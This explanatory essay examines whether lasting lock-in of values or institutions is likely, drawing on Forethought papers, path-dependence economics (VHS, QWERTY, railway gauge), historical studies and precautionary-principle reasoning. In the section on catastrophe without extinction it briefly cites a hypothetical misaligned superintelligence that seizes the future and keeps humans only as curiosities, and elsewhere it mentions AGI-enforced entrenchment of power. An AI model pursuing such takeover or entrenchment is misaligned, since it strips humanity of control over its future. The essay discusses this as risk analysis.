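MacAskill's figure is a judgement, not the output of a model. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary, he writes that he is not very confident that the events on his list will occur. However, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI itself, begins within ten years at over one in three. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, also by judgement rather than calculation.

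### A fixed chance every year

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a more general argument in their Forethought paper. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a lasting state, it will probably enter one given enough time. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that it has done so is 9.5 per cent after a century, 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent after ten thousand.

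This assumes that the society never leaves the state. If the chance of leaving is also 0.1 per cent a year, the society moves in and out, and in the long run it spends half its time in the state. That share is the chance of entering divided by the sum of the two chances, so if the chance of leaving is a hundred times smaller, the share rises to 99 per cent.

In the same model, the effect of the starting state fades over time. With both chances at 0.1 per cent, a society that starts in the state is 13.5 percentage points more likely to be there after a thousand years than one that starts outside it. After five thousand years the gap is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Tarsney models such events in the same way. If they arrive at a constant rate and push the world into one state or the other regardless of its previous state, they reduce the value of an early change as a discount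 rate would.

The argument also assumes that the yearly chance of entry stays fixed. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the society would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever entering the state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if many lasting states look possible today and later become permanently very unlikely, something has already stabilised the society to some extent. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He thinks that establishing a world that stays free and unpredictable for ever, when lock-in was a serious alternative, might be the most important development of all time.

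This answer saves the argument by weakening its conclusion. A society that has made tyranny permanently unlikely has a lasting feature, but hardly anyone would call that a danger. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some lasting feature eventually, but does not show that it will be bad or come soon.

Karnofsky adds a reason to think lock-in is easier to enter than to leave. A society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to reconsider, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. He describes lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case for the importance of this century.

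If some form of lock-in is nearly certain eventually, preventing it today may only postpone it, but people can still influence which form it takes. Suppose a society has a 0.05 per cent chance each year of entering a good permanent state and the same chance of entering a bad one. Without intervention, it has a 50 per cent chance of eventually ending up in each. Falling into the bad state now would permanently cut the chance of reaching the good one from 50 per cent to zero.

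### Lock-in escape velocity

A society could pass the point of no return before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably hold on to power for ten years. They use those years to make a further twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine extends people's life expectancy faster than they age. Someone could pass that point before any treatment for living indefinitely existed.

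Whether this works depends on how fast the regime's risk of falling shrinks. The table compares three patterns. In all of them, the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first term. In the middle column, the chance in each term is 10 per cent divided by the term number.

| Chance of surviving | 10% every term | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 terms | 59% | 79% | 82% |
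| 10 terms | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 50 terms | 0.5% | 63% | 81% |
| 1,000 terms | almost 0 | 47% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

If the risk stays constant, every regime eventually ends. If it halves each term, about 81 per cent of regimes last for ever, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few terms. The middle column shows that a falling risk does not always give a regime a chance of lasting for ever. According to MacAskill's notes, a regime has that chance only if the sum of all its future risks is finite. This requires the risk at any moment to fall faster than in proportion to 1 divided by the time elapsed.

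Longer terms can make up for much of this. In MacAskill's example, each term is twice as long as the last, so twenty terms starting at ten years add up to more than ten million years. Even with a constant 10 per cent risk of falling in each term, 12 per cent of such regimes would survive that long. All of them would fall eventually, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat values that last for millions of years or more as locked in, so the surviving 12 per cent would count.

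Schwitzgebel's calculation depends on the same assumption, because he keeps the chance of washing out at 1 per cent per million years. If it started there and halved every million years, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 98 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent. The disagreement about persistence is therefore largely about whether the risk keeps falling. A single danger that nobody can reduce would keep it from falling further. If the risk in the right-hand column never fell below 0.1 per cent a term, only about 30 per cent of regimes would survive a thousand terms, and none would last for ever.

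Entrenchment can also deepen over time. A group might first secure only its hold on power and make particular laws permanent later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this makes lock-in easier to start, because nobody has to commit all the resources, possess all the technology or decide exactly what to preserve at the outset. There may then be no single moment when values become locked in.

MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may have already begun such a process. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for over two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions enforced by AGI, the founders will have shaped the far future even though they had none of the technology that locked their values in. This is a conjecture, and the values could also have survived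 this long under a low but constant risk of being lost.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom's concept of existential risk, like Ord's, includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, even one that everyone alive survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that creates an almost worthless future but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

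On this view, bad lock-in belongs in the same category as extinction because most of the loss in both cases lies in the future. A famine or a war under a temporary government may cause terrible suffering, but survivors can rebuild and their descendants can do better. Under a permanent tyranny, later generations lose that chance, and they might vastly outnumber the people alive today.

Those who hold this view disagree about lock-in that does moderate damage. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he named Maxipok, is that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests it with a choice about world government. Suppose forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero but lock in a more authoritarian society, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later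 times. If survival without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The rule would be sound if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all converge on the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could discover what is right and not care, and that groups with different values might divide space among themselves, so the future's total value could fall anywhere between those extremes. The second objection is stronger because it holds even if some groups do converge on the best path. If it is right, a lock-in that removes a twentieth of the future's value can matter more than a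 small risk of extinction.

### Why some want certain things locked in

Basic rights are the usual example of something worth locking in, and even Karnofsky, who finds lock-in frightening by default, accepts that locking in protections for them could be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that many groups would agree that some outcomes must never happen, such as the use of weapons powerful enough to bring down civilisation. A ban with a constant yearly chance of failing, however small, would eventually fail, so a permanent ban needs a risk of failure that keeps falling.

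People who are unsure what they want from the future may also have a reason to seek stability. They could protect the conditions for later generations to deliberate while leaving the conclusions open. Ord has suggested a principle of this kind, that the only thing to lock in is a commitment to minimising lock-in.

But anyone can reason this way. MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected can seem reckless to a liberal who fears a future fascist regime, and equally to a fascist who fears liberal democracy. Sincere defenders of rights can also protect the wrong rights. The American founders' constitution protected slavery, which the country abolished by amendment in 1865. If the founders had been able to make their text permanent, they would have preserved slavery too.

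In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests using escape velocity to prolong reflection instead of entrenching a result. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, which it could perhaps do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders might then decide that they need another month, and later several more. A global convention with one month to write a constitution might adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. Each extension would be decided with more information than anyone has now, but each decision could also end the process too early. The leading country would have more reason to end its pause as its rivals caught up.

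## The case that lasting lock-in is rare

The most developed case against lock-in comes from economics. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that markets seldom stay with a mistake that someone could profit from correcting. Sceptics of long-term lock-in argue more loosely from history that no ruler, creed or empire has lasted for ever. The economists' argument is about costly mistakes, and much of it is compatible with arrangements that last for centuries.

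### Harmless, regrettable and avoidable

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees and illustrate them with the contest between two home videotape formats, VHS and Sony's Beta, which VHS won. The right-hand column gives hypothetical versions of that contest.

| Degree | What happens | How it might have looked for videotape |
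|---|---|---|
| First: harmless | An early choice lasts, but no alternative was better | The formats were equally good and chance picked VHS |
| Second: regrettable | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known | Beta later proved better, after buyers had committed themselves |
| Third: avoidable | A better option was known and feasible, and people still did not get it | Most buyers preferred Beta, but none knew that the others did too |

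They accept that harmless and regrettable path dependence are both common. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life, and a factory may keep its old machines because it has already paid for them. They count only avoidable errors as market failures, and think these are rare because somebody usually stands to profit from correcting them.

In the earlier example of an inefficient outcome, option A yields 1.0 plus 0.01 for each earlier adopter, and option B yields 0.8 plus 0.03 for each. Arthur's adopters all choose A, although B would serve a large market better. Suppose a company owns B. It has to pay the first adopter just over 0.2 to choose B, the second just over 0.17, and so on down to the seventh. The eighth prefers B without any payment. The payments total about 0.77, and over 100 adopters B produces total benefits of 228.5 against 149.5 for A, so the company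 can easily recover the money through later prices. If A has an owner too, the owner of B can still afford to bid more.

Foresight might make even this unnecessary. If everyone's benefit depends on how many people eventually join, and everyone knows the payoffs, they can all choose B because they expect the others to. This argument is limited, because the expectation that everyone will choose A can also be self-confirming, since anyone who expects the rest to pick A would be foolish to pick B alone.

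Liebowitz and Margolis also account for the cost of switching. Once 100 people have adopted A in the example, moving the market to B is worthwhile only if more than 121 more people will adopt. If fewer will, they do better with A, even though B would have been the better choice at the start.

### The videotape case

Liebowitz and Margolis tell a quite different history of videotape from Arthur's, who had used it as an example of increasing returns and suggested that the market had chosen wrongly if Beta really was the better format. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and held one hour of tape. JVC and its parent company Matsushita chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for a film. The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and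 six weeks later Matsushita had one that ran for four hours.

RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Beta machines under its own brand, charged $4 less, but VHS overtook Beta in American sales within months. By the middle of 1979 VHS led by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Beta's picture was not clearly better. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture twice and Beta's once, and found no difference once.

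The economic historian Douglas Puffert agrees that this rules out VHS as an example of an inferior product winning, but he thinks history still mattered. He cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. Sony's short playing time was a temporary handicap that may have had permanent effects. Liebowitz later replied that the larger VHS cassette was a lasting advantage, since more tape allows a higher tape speed and a better picture for any given playing time. Both accounts may be partly right, because VHS could have pulled ahead by being better and then won through feedback. Under either account, Sony's two-year head start did not lock the market in.

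### QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the standard keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. On David's account, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and students learned the layout that offices had. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, but it could not displace QWERTY, despite a claim, which David repeated, that typists who retrained on it recovered the cost within ten days.

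Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard is better than QWERTY, and they have largely won that argument. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, note that Dvorak himself conducted the 1944 US Navy study that favoured his keyboard. In a government test of 20 typists, published in 1956, typists were less accurate on Dvorak's layout, and the report advised against adopting it. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

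Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that QWERTY was an accident. In the first typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters jammed when two neighbouring bars swung up in quick succession. QWERTY put letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring bars. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have used neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

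This explains well why the inventors chose QWERTY in the 1870s, but not why people use it on laptops, which have no type bars to jam. Galbraith and Kay suggest that it persists because it alternates well between the hands and because any gain from a rival layout would be too small to matter to most users. Their comparison of layouts uses only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triples. David's account of the typing schools is also unsettled. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years when QWERTY took over.

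QWERTY is therefore at worst a small inefficiency that has lasted for about 150 years. Liebowitz and Margolis emphasize that the inefficiency is small, because retraining would cost more than it is worth. But how long it has lasted is more relevant to whether early events can have lasting effects.

### Lasting without being a mistake

The width of railway track is an even clearer case of a durable accident. As Puffert tells it, the engineer George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways where he had gained his experience, and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, and early choices still shape practice in every significant part of the world. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could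 start again, but they do not think the gain would justify converting the track.

Under the economists' classification, the choice of railway gauge was not an avoidable error, since the early builders could not foresee how networks would grow. The resulting path dependence has still lasted for two centuries, but it is not a long-term risk, because the width of railway track has little effect on how good the future is.

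Britain's continued use of small coal wagons comes closer to an avoidable error. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott, who estimated that replacing them with modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. Collieries and other private owners owned many of them. Regulation required the railways either to carry antiquated wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners heavily, so no railway could have captured enough of the gain to make the change worthwhile.

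Whether this counts as avoidable depends on what it would have cost to change the regulations earlier, which Scott did not estimate. Liebowitz and Margolis's test treats the cost of getting people to agree like any other cost, so an existing arrangement is not inefficient if agreement would be too expensive. Taken strictly, the test would find no failure in a tyranny whose subjects would lose more than they gained by overthrowing it. The test is sensible for judging whether a policy would help, but it does not measure how long an arrangement will last or how much harm it does.

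### Where the remedies are missing

The remedies also depend on conditions that often hold in markets but not in other settings. The owner of a better videotape format can pay early buyers and recover the money later. Nobody owns the climate, and the people who would gain most from a stable climate in 2200 cannot pay anyone today. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that other economists expect market failure for such reasons, including that some of the people affected are not yet born and that some cannot coordinate. They answer that if private action cannot fix a problem, perhaps nothing else can. If they are right, lock-in outside markets is harder to escape, so their answer does not support the claim that it is rare.

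In politics, the same remedies can preserve lock-in. A dictator who in effect owns the state has the most to lose from a change of course, and can use foresight and coordination to prevent one. The profit motive that helped VHS overtake Beta would help the incumbent in that setting.

### Experiments with parallel histories

History runs only once, so nobody can check directly whether a different early accident would have produced a different winner. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running the same market several times in parallel. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds", where all download counts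 began at zero, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

The same songs did better in some worlds than in others, and popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, measured by a song's success among the independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

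This is strong evidence that small early differences can change which option wins. It provides little evidence about how long the winner stays ahead, because each person took part only once and nobody tested whether a successful song could later be displaced.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested directly whether a better platform would displace an inferior one, and found no lock-in. Their subjects played 60 rounds of competition between two trading platforms and "never got stuck on the inferior platform", even when it had a large head start, according to their summary as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009).

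Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, and also ran it with one number changed. Groups of four, with two players of each of two types, chose between platforms for 15 rounds, though only one platform was available in the first five. In one version, each player earned 9 points after fees if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. With the original payoffs, more than 80 per cent of choices went to the better platform once players' choices had stabilised.

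The researchers then raised one reward from 13 points to 24, before fees. A player earned it by being on the worse platform with both players of the other type but without the other player of their own type. The better platform's share fell below 30 per cent over the last ten rounds. Standard theory implies that the change should make no difference, because nobody can earn this reward when all four players are on the same platform. Across the experiment, a head start for the worse platform also made people about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one.

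Heggedal and Helland say that even these failures were not QWERTY outcomes, because the groups never settled on the worse platform. With the higher reward, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next in the final set of games, against 4 per cent with the original payoffs. The experiments show that people can fail to coordinate without getting stuck. But they also gave lock-in little chance to develop, since players could see the payoffs, switch without losing an investment and stop after 15 rounds.

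### Bombed cities and a relocated airport

Wars provide larger tests of lock-in, because if increasing returns hold a city in place, destroying much of it might let a rival overtake it for good. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein examined 303 Japanese cities after the Allied bombing of the Second World War. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 that was due to bombing, and compared it with growth from 1947 to 1960. They estimated a coefficient of −1.048, where 0 would mean that the losses were permanent and −1 that the cities had reversed them completely. After adjusting for prewar growth, they estimated −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965.

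Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends. Davis and Weinstein estimate that the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, and they consider these figures too low. Returning refugees therefore cannot explain the whole recovery. In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight industries, they found that a city typically regained even the industries it had before the war.

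The same authors traced population across Japan's regions over 8,000 years. The rankings of regions by population density in 725 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.71, despite the rise and fall of feudalism, two centuries of isolation, and then industrialisation. They attribute this mainly to geography, such as access to rivers, coasts and plains. If they are right, the ranking persisted without path dependence, because the same regions would have become densely populated whatever happened early on.

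Germany's main airport hub is evidence against this case, because it suggests that lock-in can last. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007; published 2011) examines what happened to the hub after the country was divided. In 1937 Berlin handled 30.8 per cent of German air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5 per cent. In 1988 Berlin had 8.4 per cent of West Germany's traffic and Frankfurt 36.5 per cent. Germany reunited in 1990 and moved its parliament back to Berlin, but by 2002 the hub showed no sign of returning.

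Frankfurt's lead does not seem to come from a better location. In 2002 it drew 4.55 million departing passengers from within 50 kilometres of the airport, fewer than Berlin's 5.07 million. Its lead came from people changing planes, who made up 49 per cent of its departures. Germany was the only European country in the comparison with a different leading airport in 2002 than in 1937. This is consistent with a hub that could have been in either city and stayed where history had put it, though twelve years is a short time to judge whether it will move back.

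Redding and colleagues also explain why bombing may be a poor test. Roads, property rights and some buildings survived, and gave people a natural place to rebuild. Increasing returns may also have helped Hiroshima recover. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that the pattern of activity within the city returned within five years, and explains this with a model in which people and jobs strongly attract one another. The division of Germany, by contrast, lasted for more than 40 years, and most people expected it to be permanent, so airlines had good reason to invest elsewhere. A shock may need to last long enough for people to build up the alternative before it has a permanent effect. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a similar contrast between bombed cities in West Germany, which recovered much as Japan's did, and those in East Germany, which did not follow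 the same pattern.

Other research claims much longer effects, linking modern incomes or attitudes to events in the same places centuries ago. The economic historian Morgan Kelly showed in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these results are less secure than they look. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so a hundred districts may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent observations. When Kelly replaced the historical variable with randomly generated patterns that also varied smoothly across the map, they often explained the modern data about as well. This removes much of the statistical support for some of the most striking examples, though it does not rule out lasting effects.

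### Fossil-fuel plant

Lock-in matters most today in energy. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) introduced the term "carbon lock-in" and argued that fossil-fuel technology and the institutions around it had developed together and now reinforced each other. Power companies, regulators, engineering schools and customers had all adapted to the same system, so a cheaper alternative might not displace it.

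In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it ran as similar infrastructure has in the past, with no further measures to cut emissions. Planned infrastructure would bring the total to about 850 billion. Pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot allow about 510 billion. Actual emissions from this infrastructure could be lower, because owners can close plants early or run them less.

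Cheap solar power has already weakened the case for building more coal plants. The coal plant in the earlier example cost 6 cents a unit to build and run but only 3 cents to keep running. A rival power source that costs between 3 and 6 cents will therefore stop a new plant from being built but won't close an existing one. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and found that battery storage had become 93 per cent cheaper since 2010. Real coal plants vary widely in cost, and solar power needs storage or backup at night, but the example shows why falling prices affect new construction first.

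Factors other than price can also keep coal in use. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after more than 140 years of coal power. In the same year, China began building more than 90 gigawatts of new coal plants, even though it also installed more solar power than any other country. Unruh's point about institutions still applies where regulators guarantee coal plants an income or local governments depend on the plants.

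Liebowitz and Margolis would class an old plant that undercuts its replacement as harmless path dependence, since an owner who has already paid for it is right to keep using it. Their example assumes that the owner bears the costs, but much of the damage from carbon dioxide falls on other people. Their argument is stronger on how long lock-in lasts. As Puffert notes, persistence that rests only on durable equipment ends when the equipment wears out. Fossil-fuel infrastructure is therefore unlikely to be locked in permanently, but the warming it causes will outlast it by centuries, so a temporary lock-in can have nearly irreversible effects.

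### Whole societies

There have always been people who wanted to stop their societies from changing. Karnofsky lists reasons why even emperors and dictators with enormous power failed. They died, and power changed in the handover. New generations replaced the ones they had shaped. They could not watch everything in their territory, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Other states could attack them. Many modern governments also want to improve things rather than preserve them.

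People are also poor at recognising which arrangements will last. Redding and colleagues cite West German polls from the 1980s in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected reunification in their lifetime. Germany reunified less than a year after the Berlin Wall fell. The polls are a reason to doubt confident claims that a regime is permanent, but also confident claims that nothing will last.

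In Karnofsky's account, the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that competition between societies would continue even with very advanced technology and would keep the world changing. A government with complete control at home could still lose to a more efficient neighbour. Hanson has also argued that large, complex systems, including software and organisations, tend to become harder to adapt as they age. If that holds for governments, a regime built to last for ever would slowly lose its ability to respond to new problems. But decay alone might not end the regime if no rival were left to replace it.

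Continued competition would not necessarily leave the future open either. Karnofsky points out that Hanson's own picture is fairly predictable, with population growing until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. No ruler would have chosen this outcome or locked in particular values by decree, but life could stay much the same for a very long time. If competition leads to this outcome from almost any starting point, the result is persistent but not path-dependent, and trying to choose good values now would achieve little. But if people can still decide whether such competition continues, that decision could have lasting effects.

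Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and says he is far from confident in his reasoning about it. He adds that most of the argument holds without it. If advanced AI hands the world over to digital people or to machines, this century would still be humans' last chance to shape that transition, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. The claim that AI could transform the world is therefore separate from the claim that it could fix the world's course, though the two often appear together.

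### What would settle the matter

In economics, the decisive evidence would be a well-documented case in which a worse option survived for decades even though people knew of a better one and the gain from switching exceeded every cost, including the cost of changing the rules. The coal wagon case lacks only an estimate of the cost of changing the rules. Laboratory tests would be better if players could invest in a platform, could not see some of the payoffs and played for many more than 15 rounds. More cases like the German airport, in which a long disturbance ends and researchers can see whether the old pattern returns, would help separate the effects of history from those of geography.

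For societies, it would be most useful to know how an institution's yearly risk of ending changes with age, because a regime can last forever only if that risk keeps falling fast enough. Historians could estimate this for dynasties, constitutions and churches, but they would need to include the short-lived ones that left few records.

Such data could not settle the question over millions of years. Suppose researchers followed 100 institutions for 100 years each and none ended. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the risk of an institution ending could still be as high as 0.03 per cent a year. At that rate, only about 5 per cent of the institutions would survive for 10,000 years, and practically none for a million. Nor can a long list of fallen empires rule out lasting lock-in, because it shows how often regimes ended while rulers aged, subjects could hide and rivals could invade, but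 not how long one would last if technology removed those causes.

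## The case for precaution

Nobody yet knows how likely lasting lock-in is, but advocates of precaution argue that people can have good reason to act before anyone does. Economists among them point out that people can't undo an irreversible step in response to what they learn later. Lawyers and philosophers appeal to the precautionary principle. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of an extreme loss can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Writers often treat these arguments as one, but each rests on different assumptions, and a possible lock-in may satisfy only some of them.

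### Keeping the chance to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made the economic argument for precaution. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner could simply replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and choose the option with the larger total. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

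The method fails because it leaves out what people will learn later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a planner can preserve or convert to farmland. If the planner waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it brings a total of 320 and converting it brings 140. If the forest proves ordinary, preserving it brings 60 and converting it 140. A planner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who has already cleared the forest cannot. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes that planner as "locked into" development.

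Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. There is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is safe, in which case deploying it now gains 30, and a 20 per cent chance that it is unsafe, in which case deploying it loses 100. The expected value of deploying now is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. Never deploying has a value of zero, so a simple comparison of the two favours deploying now.

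The government could also wait for tests that will show whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, the delay reduces the gain from 30 to 20. If it is unsafe, the government never deploys it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, four times as much as deploying now.

The tests might also be inconclusive. Deploying late without new information would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so the government would abandon the technology and get zero. If the tests reveal the truth with probability q, waiting is worth 16q. This is more than 4 whenever q is above 25 per cent, so the delay can be justified even if the tests will probably be inconclusive.

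In this example the quasi-option value, the value of still being able to use the test results, is 16. This is how much more waiting is worth with informative tests than without them. The OECD chapter uses the term for a smaller amount, the gain from waiting over the best immediate decision, which is 16 − 4 = 12. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the first quantity is the value of learning if one waits, and that the second, which investment economists use, is the net value of waiting.

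The result depends on irreversibility. If the government could withdraw an unsafe technology after losing only 10, deploying at once would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22, which is more than waiting is worth. Deploying now is better whenever the possible loss is below 40. The argument also requires that the government will learn something by waiting. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance is permanent.

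Climate policy is harder because both acting and waiting involve something irreversible. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but warming continues while governments wait. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, describes how the prospect of learning more can therefore favour either more or less action today, depending on preferences and sunk costs.

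Researchers have rarely measured quasi-option value, and their results differ. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what respondents would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and hypothetical, so the Costa Rican result is probably the better guide to how much learning matters in a real land-use decision.

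### From Rio to Wingspread

The legal argument grew out of cases in which regulators had waited too long. For example, they had no scientific proof at first that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". It does not specify which measures to take, and a state can still refuse a measure because it costs too much.

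Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the organisers. The statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment. It says that people should take precautions, not just that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and it puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. It also calls for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

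Some versions of the precautionary principle are even stricter. One, which Daniel Steel gives as an example in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm.

| Version | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Not using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
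| Wingspread | A threat of harm to health or the environment | Taking precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Steel's strict example | A bare possibility of irreversible harm | A ban |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the Wingspread version requires the proponent to show safety only to some agreed standard. Critics often assume that it requires proof of absolute safety, which nobody could provide, but the entry calls this a misconception. The burden of proof also affects how much people learn. If a company may sell a product until someone proves it harmful, it has a reason not to investigate. Requiring the company to show first that the product is safe gives it a reason to test.

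These rules also change how much evidence of harm a regulator needs. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they accept that a chemical causes a disease, because a false finding can mislead later research. A regulator has to compare how much harm would come from approving something dangerous with how much would come from refusing something safe. In the technology example, when nobody can learn more, deploying is worthwhile only if the chance of safety exceeds 100/130, or about 77 per cent. A regulator should therefore refuse once the chance of harm passes about 23 per cent, which is far short of proof. But nobody can make this calculation reliably for threats whose probability is unknown.

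### When the worst case should decide

The maximin rule does not use probabilities. People who follow it compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the technology example, they would not deploy the technology, because losing 100 is worse than getting nothing.

As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious, since it would still forbid the technology if it were 99.9 per cent certain to be safe. In another example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the other's, 5. But if the better outcome has a 99 per cent chance, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

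The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
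- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities, not just imaginable ones.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The buyer accepts a small, certain loss, the premium, to avoid a ruinous one. Under the fourth condition, a far-fetched story cannot justify a worldwide ban.

Gardiner thinks climate change fits this pattern. An earlier paper, *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner 2004), quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that cutting emissions would cost the United States about 2 per cent of its output every year. Income per head would still double, but in 2062 instead of 2060. If that is right, people today have little to lose by caution, and their descendants might avoid a catastrophe. The philosopher Henry Shue adds that weak climate policy could be "the last gamble possible". A society that sets off an irreversible collapse may not be able to recover and choose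 again, as it could after losing an ordinary bet.

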